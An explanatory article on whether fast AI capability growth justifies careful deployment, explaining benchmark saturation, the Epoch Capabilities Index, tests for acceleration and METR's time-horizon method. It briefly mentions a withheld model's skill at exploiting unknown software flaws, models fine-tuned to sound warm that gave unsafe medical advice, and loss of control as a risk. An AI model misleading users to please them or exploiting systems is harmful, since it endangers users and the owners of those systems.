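# Rapid growth in AI capabilities as a reason for careful deployment: the trends cited and how they are measured

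## The argument from fast progress to careful release

AI developers, outside evaluators and governments often argue that, because the most capable AI models are improving quickly, companies should take more care over how they release, use and train new ones. Anthropic made this argument in one sentence in the abstract of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it introduced in April 2026. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and reports its tests.) Anthropic wrote that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against making the model generally available. The sentence leaves out the steps between measuring the increase and deciding how to release the model, and most of the disagreement is about those steps.

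A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can leave the class without changing when better ones arrive. A capability is something a model can do when set up and prompted well, which differs from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write an attack on a software flaw but refuse nearly every request for one. Developers usually measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. General availability means release to any paying or public user. Internal deployment means use of a model inside the company that built it, which can start long before a release or happen without one. Anthropic's staff, for example, had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card came out.

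### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The capabilities of frontier models are rising quickly.
2. Finding a new model's risks and building safeguards takes time, and that time does not shrink as fast as capabilities grow.
3. Some mistakes in deployment are hard to undo.
4. Avoiding those mistakes is worth giving up some of the benefits of earlier or wider use.

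So developers should wait, restrict access or slow down.

Measurements can support or undercut the claim that AI capabilities are rising quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped prepare, concluded that general-purpose AI was improving faster than many experts had anticipated. It also said that progress up to 2030 could plateau, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

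The claim that safeguards lag behind is mostly about institutions, specifically how long companies take to test a model, how long governments take to make rules, and how competition affects both. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. They add that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Testing inside a company can also lag. Anthropic admitted that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. But the lag is not inevitable. AI can also automate some of the work of collecting and analysing evidence about risks, and under this argument a developer whose safety work kept pace with its models' progress would have no reason to slow down.

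How hard a mistake is to undo depends a good deal on how the model is released. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, although this disrupts customers who have built products on it. Withdrawal also does not undo the harm an attacker has already done with the model.

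The last premise, which usually goes unstated, is a value judgement. No benchmark can determine how much delay to a medical treatment is acceptable in exchange for a given reduction in the risk of a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, is unusually open about this trade-off. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still asks the industry to slow its capability gains "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

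### Level, rate, acceleration and jump

"AI is advancing fast" can mean several things, and they justify different precautions. In an example with invented numbers, a developer finishes a new model every six months and scores each one on a scale with no maximum. Once a model reaches 60 points, it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without help.

| Model | Score | Gain over the previous model |
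|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | – |
| B | 24 | 4 |
| C | 28 | 4 |
| D | 32 | 4 |
| E | 38 | 6 |
| F | 46 | 8 |
| G | 70 | 24 |
| H | 82 | 12 |

The level of ability is the score. Model G, at 70, is past the danger point, and it would be just as dangerous if the developer had taken twenty years to reach that score. A high level justifies immediate safeguards that match what the model can do, but it gives no information about the next model.

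The rate of growth is the gain per period, which is 4 points every half-year from A to D. It determines how long a test result stays useful and how early work on safeguards has to begin. If safeguards for a 60-point model take a year to build, a developer whose models gain 4 points per half-year has to start when they reach 52, and one whose models gain 12 has to start at 36. The starting point is $T - rL$, where $T$ is the danger level, $r$ is the rate and $L$ is the time the safeguards take to build. A high rate is therefore a reason to retest sooner and leave a wider margin, even while current models are harmless.

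Acceleration means that the rate of progress is rising, as it does from D to F, where the gains go from 4 to 6 to 8 points. Extrapolating from D at 4 points per model would have predicted a score of 40 for F, which scored 46. Acceleration is therefore a reason to distrust any schedule based on past progress. It also gives the best reason of the four to slow development itself, at least if safety work keeps its old pace, because the gap between the two then widens with every model.

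Model G is a jump. It gained 24 points, when the earlier trend implied a gain of 10. Model H then gained 12, in line with the earlier trend, so the later scores are 14 points higher than they would have been but the underlying trend is unchanged. A jump calls for a thorough new assessment of that one model, since tests of F are a poor guide to G. It is weak evidence for slowing down work on H. But when G appears, nobody has H's score yet, and a single result above the trend fits a jump and a new, faster trend about equally well.

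The term "acceleration" is more ambiguous when growth is exponential. A quantity that doubles at fixed intervals grows by more in each period, although its proportional growth rate stays constant. Analysts normally give the doubling time for such a quantity, and by acceleration they mean that the doubling time is getting shorter. Fox's early 2026 explainer, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes such a change in the length of software task that AI models can complete. That length had doubled about every 7 months, but from some point in 2024 it seemed to double about every 3.5. Over a year, the slower trend multiplies the task length by $2^{12/7} \approx 3.3$ and the faster one by $2^{12/3.5} \approx 10.8$. Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. This is good advice for deciding how early to prepare, but it is less useful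 for deciding whether to release a particular model, where current capability matters most. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, Amodei takes the slope as a reason to act on development itself, calling the growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

All four claims appear in Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. The company described a leap in scores over its previous best model and reported gains above its earlier trend. It also warned that keeping risks low could become a major challenge if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. But it attributed the decision to withhold the model largely to its cybersecurity skills, which included finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. That reason depends on the level of those skills and would have applied even if they had developed in small steps, so the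 phrase "large increase" slightly misdescribes the reasoning. In a footnote, Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had not required the decision.

### What caution can consist of

The mildest response is to release a model on schedule with more safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and monitoring of use. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did this in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that new models might help novices develop biological weapons. Developers can also repeat a risk assessment once capabilities have advanced by a certain amount, instead of waiting for a fixed date. Anthropic's policy partly works this way. When the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes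 the analysis.

Restricted access goes further by giving some users the model before others. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 on this principle. According to *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" in 2026 because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities.

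Limits on internal deployment address a different danger, that a model causes damage inside the company before any customer sees it. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of this risk, its first for any model, before letting staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely. The most drastic option is to delay or slow training, as a widely signed open letter demanded in 2023 and Amodei's essay urged in a milder form. This is the only one of these measures that postpones the capability itself, but it also has the greatest downside if competitors carry on.

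These measures don't substitute well for each other. Keeping a model from the public does nothing about an accident on the developer's own servers, and an internal review does little about misuse after release. Anyone who argues for caution therefore also has to show which kind is needed.

### Asilomar and the evidence dilemma

Concern about fast AI progress predates current models. In early 2017, researchers and others at a conference in Asilomar, California, drew up 23 principles for AI. GeekWire noted that scientists had met in the same place in 1975 to define the limits of biotechnology. One of the 23 principles, the Capability Caution Principle, is that without a consensus "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".

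This is a modest statement about what people know. It makes no claim about speed and does not recommend delay. Conn (2017) interprets it more strongly in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, arguing that it is safer to assume that no upper limit exists until there is evidence of what AI can achieve. The article was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. Assuming that there is no limit requires much more preparation than declining to assume that there is one.

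The experts Conn interviewed mostly accepted the principle, but for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared it to cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case. If the assumption proved wrong, he said, "we will still be in great shape". This assumes that preparing unnecessarily would sacrifice little. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the principle as a scientist but objected to what he saw as its implication that superhuman AI was close. He thought this distracted from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI. Guruduth Banavar of IBM supported the principle because he wanted no artificial limits on how advanced AI could become, which is nearly the opposite of arguing for restraint.

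The "evidence dilemma" states the problem more fully, and it does concern speed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a choice between two errors. Policymakers who act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities (a jump, in the terms used above) could even make mitigation impossible. The 2026 edition keeps both errors but emphasizes the rate of progress, because capabilities evolve quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. It also warns that acting too early can entrench interventions that don't work.

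The dilemma does not by itself favour caution, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. But *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that postponing action for lack of "enough" evidence could leave policymakers unable to act when they need to. The paper draws on the history of global warming and the ozone hole, where scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction motivated people to look. It recommends that governments start with policies that help researchers find and study risks. This makes the dilemma somewhat less severe, because a disclosure rule based on a mistaken fear does far less harm than a ban based on one. It does not settle what to do with a finished model while the evidence comes in.

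### The case for early release

People who favour wide and early access do not generally deny that progress is fast, and one can argue for release from much the same premise. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive predicted "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and said they would be "sobering for everybody".

Part of that case is that tests before release miss some harms that show up only in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Defenders also need practice with a model to fix the weaknesses it can find, and if rival developers will soon match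 it, each month of withholding shortens the defenders' head start. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, so this point could support either release or withholding. Anthropic partly acknowledged the point when it gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software but withheld it from everyone else.

Withholding models can also make it harder for society to adjust. "Society and the model will evolve together", Altman says in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), where he worries about a future in which a handful of companies or people control the technology. In the invented series, the public sees gains of 8, 24 and 12 points after model E if the developer releases every model, but a single jump of 44 points if it holds back F and G and then releases H.

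Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports the value judgement behind this position. Altman would not give up AI's benefits, and people's freedom to use it, for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" for one laboratory to hold the technology and share out the gains. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the rules Anthropic proposes would apply only to frontier models. Altman would not accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI, and when Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman backed the call the same day.

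The two camps therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest, and mainly about which harms people can recover from. Learning from use works when early mistakes are small, visible and correctable, as a wave of scams may be, but it works badly for a biological weapon because the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

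## Benchmark scores and the indices that combine them

Most evidence that AI capabilities are rising quickly starts with benchmark scores. A score is the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a model gets right, as marked by a program or a person. Scores work well for ranking two models that took the same test under the same conditions, but they are a poor measure of growth because they must stay between 0% and 100%, while ability has no such limits.

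FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI also reported scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench in its announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

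Tier 4 scores have risen by more than 92 percentage points and can rise by at most 2.4 more, however good later models are. The resulting plateau will not be evidence that progress has slowed. Scores can also hide differences between models at the bottom of the range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better. The usable range is often narrower than 0% to 100%, because random guessing averages 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below full marks.

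### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so no single one can cover a long period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many of them into one scale. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the method. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

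$$\text{expected score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's steepness, meaning how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

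Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1 and that a developer's best model improves from $C = 140$ to $C = 155$. On three benchmarks of different difficulty, the same improvement looks like this:

| Benchmark difficulty $D$ | Score at $C = 140$ | Score at $C = 155$ | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 95% | 99% | 4 |
| 140 | 50% | 82% | 32 |
| 160 | 12% | 38% | 26 |

A press release could describe this model as a small refinement or a huge leap, depending on the benchmark it quoted. Solving the equation for ability gives $C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the score. By this formula, going from 50% to 51% takes 0.4 points of ability, while going from 98% to 99% takes 7. Near the ceiling, a few badly worded questions can shift the estimate as much as several months of real progress. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with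 a toy model of the index, in which the error on one ability estimate is 0.75 points when the benchmark is informative and 4 points when the AI model scores 95%.

Steepness determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Tier 4 must be far steeper than the benchmarks in the table. Scores on it rose from 5% to 97.6%, a change of about 6.6 in $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Epoch AI's trend line for the best models rose by roughly 16 points over the same months, which implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.4. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI revised the problems and both scores lie near the ends of the range. At that steepness, a model goes from 10% to 90% by gaining 11 points of ability. The best models gained that much in less than a year.

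The abilities, difficulties and steepness values are not known beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together, which is possible because models share benchmarks. Suppose an older model took only the first two tests in the table and a newer one took only the last two. If the steepness is known, their scores of 50% and 82% on the shared test imply that the newer model's ability is 15 points higher. The older model's 95% on the easy test implies that the test's difficulty is 30 points below that model's ability, and the newer model's 38% on the hard test implies a difficulty 5 points above the newer model's ability. The equation then predicts that the older model would score 12% on the hard test, which it never took.

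With two models this would be guesswork, because the steepness is unknown too. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, then chose the values that minimized the squared prediction errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. By August 2026 the index used about 50 benchmarks.

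The benchmark scores do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every steepness. Epoch AI therefore fixes two models by convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A value of 150 has no meaning by itself, and a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130. However, Epoch AI holds that equal differences mean equal improvements, so going from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as going from 140 to 150.

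Ho and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in a model's ability score by moving that score until the fit got 5% worse. For its later intervals, Epoch AI refitted the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. The recent intervals extend about 3 points either way, so the order of the top models is uncertain. Existing scores also change when new results are added. In data that ended in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead.

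A single number can predict a model's benchmark scores fairly well, though it can't describe everything the model can do. Ho and colleagues found that it explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The errors follow a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models scoring higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong essay, splits the index into four abilities, partly because some tasks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both.

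Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score on its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), despite being very capable in its own field. A model that was good only at something dangerous could therefore look unremarkable. Epoch AI also publishes indices for single fields, such as software engineering and mathematics, which are usually more relevant to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. The general index is more useful for measuring the pace of progress.

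### Tests for acceleration

Ho and colleagues first tested whether their method could detect an acceleration. They simulated test scores in which models suddenly started improving twice as fast, and under moderate noise the method detected the change within two to three months. But in simulations without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. On real data it found a break in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast, just short of the factor of 2 they had set as their threshold.

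Epoch AI then studied the question more closely, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, only 17 of which had set a new record. It compared a single straight line through the records with two joined lines, trying 5,000 possible dates for the join. The best two-line fit had growth of about 8 points a year before 8 April 2024 and about 15 after. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used standard measures that penalise the extra parameters. The two-line version still scored better, and it did so in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the measure.

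The evidence for some speed-up is decent, but the size and date of the speed-up are quite uncertain. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI also did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so this analysis can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did include curves of that kind, and it looked beyond the ECI. The study covered four measures:

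- the ECI, mostly from 2023 onward
- the time horizon from METR, an independent evaluator, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

For each measure, the analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. This is a better test than comparing how well the curves fit past data, since a flexible curve can fit nearly any past data.

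Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor for all three was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024. These models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate.

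WeirdML V2 was the exception: a single straight line fit its scores best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

The three measures that accelerated draw mainly on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on these fields, and computers can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check. The finding is therefore direct evidence about software but only indirect evidence about fields such as persuasion or laboratory biology.

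In an update based on data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. It used the 13 reasoning models and 10 other models that led their group on release. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5, from February 2025, as a reasoning model, so the two trend lines overlap only briefly and the comparison is mostly between two periods. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was also already almost 5 points above the other, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

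These are the index values for some of the leading models in that data set, next to the value of the 14-point line on the day each came out:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 160.1 |
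| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 162.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | 163.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | 163.7 |

On this index, progress has been fast and roughly steady since late 2024. The acceleration happened around 2024 and is not evidence that the pace was still increasing in 2026. The summer's models scored slightly below the trend line, but well within the normal scatter. Extending the line gives a score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. GPT-6 Astra and the other autumn models came too late to be included in this data set.

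Other composite scores are harder to read as a trend. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in September 2026, which the firm called the highest score so far (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Two months later, the model's successor ranked first with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A score of 66 would have ranked higher, so the firm had presumably changed the test or dropped the older model from the ranking. The one-point drop therefore probably doesn't reflect a decline in capability.

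### Anthropic's index and the Mythos Preview jump

Outsiders can't calculate an index value for a model they can't access, so Anthropic maintains its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which can include unreleased models. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference note, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI values are not directly comparable. Outsiders also can't check whether the internal benchmarks favour Anthropic's models.

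Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, was well above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic's estimate of how much steeper the trend had become depended heavily on where it placed the break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate is based on little more than the difference between two models, and a large gain over such a short time gives a high annual rate.

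Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, the company fitted a line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, equivalent to being about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above it, which is within the error and equivalent to less than one month.

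Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that the jump was a one-off. It shows that whatever produced Mythos Preview had not yet improved all of Anthropic's models. But it belongs to a different line of models and scored lower than Mythos Preview, so its score is little help in predicting how good the next frontier model would be. Nine days is also too short for a change in the pace of research to show up in a finished product.

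The two explanations predict different gains over the next six months. After a one-off jump, the frontier should gain about 6.8 points, at the old slope. If growth had really risen to 28.8 points a year, it should gain 14.4. That difference of 7.6 points would be clear even with errors of 3 points either way. After two months, the predictions differ by only 2.5 points, too little to tell them apart. In April 2026, then, the AECI could not show whether Anthropic's later models would improve faster.

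Later evidence is mixed. Mythos Preview is not in Epoch AI's September data, and the public frontier stayed close to its 14-point line through the summer. But in November 2026, METR used AECI data to estimate that Anthropic's progress had become about 1.9 times as fast. Both findings can be true because the public index follows the best released model from any company, while the AECI follows only Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones.

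### Whether the points are equal

All of these comparisons of speed assume that a one-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. A thermometer does, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. On a maths test, someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than a friend who gets 4, but hardly "50% better". Lewis thinks AI benchmarks have the same limitation and can usually show which model is better, but not by how much. Without equal units, "fast" and "accelerating" have no fixed meaning.

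The ECI's units come from the S-shaped curve in its equation, which Epoch AI assumed for every benchmark. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted equally well. He acknowledges that the choice between these two hardly changes the overall picture. But the data would allow much stranger scales if each benchmark could have its own curve. The choice of measure matters even more. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so progress that forms a straight line on the ECI is exponential growth in time horizon.

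There is also some evidence that the intervals don't match people's impressions. By Ho and colleagues' method, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the earlier step had impressed many users more. This may be because data on the older models are sparse, or because the units are unequal.

More specifically, Lewis worries that the tests changed together with the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. He found that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If the index has partly turned into a measure of reasoning, steady progress could look like a sudden acceleration. METR's time horizon also joins easier task sets to harder ones, so its agreement with the ECI might come from the same flaw. Lewis calls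 his evidence "far from conclusive", since the newer benchmarks could be sharper without distorting anything.

Part of the acceleration finding survives the loss of equal units. Suppose that true capability is some unknown smooth function $f$ of the index value $C$. Then its rate of growth is

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(C) = f'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

$C$ is the same just before and just after a sudden break, so $f'(C)$ is also the same and cancels out of the ratio of the two growth rates. A smooth $f$ therefore can't create or remove a sharp break, and if growth on the index nearly doubles at some moment, growth in true capability nearly doubles then too.

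This reply has limits. Epoch AI's 8 and 15 points are each averages over about two years, and its data leave the date of the break uncertain by more than a year. The reply also doesn't help with comparisons between distant parts of the scale, such as progress in 2023 against 2026. And it assumes that $f$ is smooth, whereas Lewis claims that the change of benchmarks put a kink in the scale at the time of the break.

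Ho and colleagues found that ECI values explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, although the two projects use different tasks. This agreement is good evidence that both rank models sensibly, but weaker evidence for the 2024 break, because both may have changed their mix of tasks at about the same time. The best check would be a single unchanged test, wide enough to cover models from before and after 2024. WeirdML V2 comes closest to this among Epoch AI's four measures. It shows no acceleration, but it has so little early data that this is only modest evidence against one.

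A scale can also be useful for planning even if its units aren't equal in any deep sense. If straight lines on the ECI keep predicting the next models' scores, a developer can use them to decide when to have safeguards ready. Epoch AI tests whether the lines do predict later scores by fitting them to earlier data and comparing them with later data. The record is good but not perfect. A line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores, because reasoning models were about to arrive.

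Progress can also be described using only the models' ranking and release dates. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model had held the lead for much more than three months. This is true on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. But how long a model leads depends on how often companies release models, as Lewis points out about ranks in general. If a company split one big improvement into a hundred small releases, the lead would pass from model to model far more often without any extra progress.

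The time it takes others to catch up is less sensitive to this. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and about eight months later, in April 2026, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 1 point higher on the index, a lead within the error. For a company that withholds a model so that defenders can prepare, this delay is more useful to know than the gap in index points, because it indicates how long the head start might last.

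Evaluators can take a similar approach to dangerous capabilities. They can choose a warning task, such as breaking into a poorly defended network, and a harder task that would be dangerous, then record when a model first completes each. The months between the two dates are the time developers had to respond, and measuring them requires no unit of capability. Lewis himself recommends moving from general capability to specific questions like these. But the interval is known only after a model completes the second task. Predicting it means judging how much harder the second task is than the first, which again requires some assumption about distance.

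## Measuring models by how long tasks take people

METR, an independent evaluator, measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define a model's time horizon. This is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Much of the metric's appeal is its unit, since most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in an afternoon.

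METR's chart of these horizons became one of the best-known pieces of evidence that AI is advancing quickly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown, including from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by choosing tasks, and Kwa and colleagues used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. Longer ones include fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours). The longest take about 30 hours. Software scores every attempt, so each task needs a clear definition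 of success.

METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks, and times them. They generally get the same instructions as the AI models. The study used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needed 2 hours and another needed 8, METR records 4. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

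METR then connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and lets it act repeatedly, and adjusts the set-up on some practice tasks. This is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. In the original study, each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the researchers set the pass mark at roughly what skilled people achieved.

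For each model, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the one for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), including the S-shaped curve $\sigma$, with $\log_2 h$ in place of ability and $\log_2 t$ in place of difficulty. But METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people on it, while the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the model's results most probable, and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

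A task exactly as long as the horizon has $p = 0.5$. Solving the equation for any other success rate gives

$$t_p = h \cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Take a model with a 10-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. For a success rate of 80%, $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.386$, and dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.31. The task has to be 2.31 halvings shorter than 10 hours, and $10 / 2^{2.31} \approx 2.0$, so the model's 80% horizon is about 2 hours. The same curve gives these predictions:

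| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which is how long it takes the horizon to double. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the points' closeness to a line is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method.

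### What a ten-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries its estimates, explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is. A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean, as people often assume, that a model can work by itself for ten hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent that runs all night on a simple job doesn't thereby have a long horizon, and neither does one that solves 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row. METR counts that as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work.

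The 50% figure can also mislead, because a model doesn't have even odds on every task of the stated length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. So a user who knows how long a task takes a person still knows fairly little about whether GPT-5 can do it.

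The time horizon is also defined by how long a task takes someone new to the job. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, a ten-hour horizon would mean between half an hour and two hours of work for someone who already knew the code.

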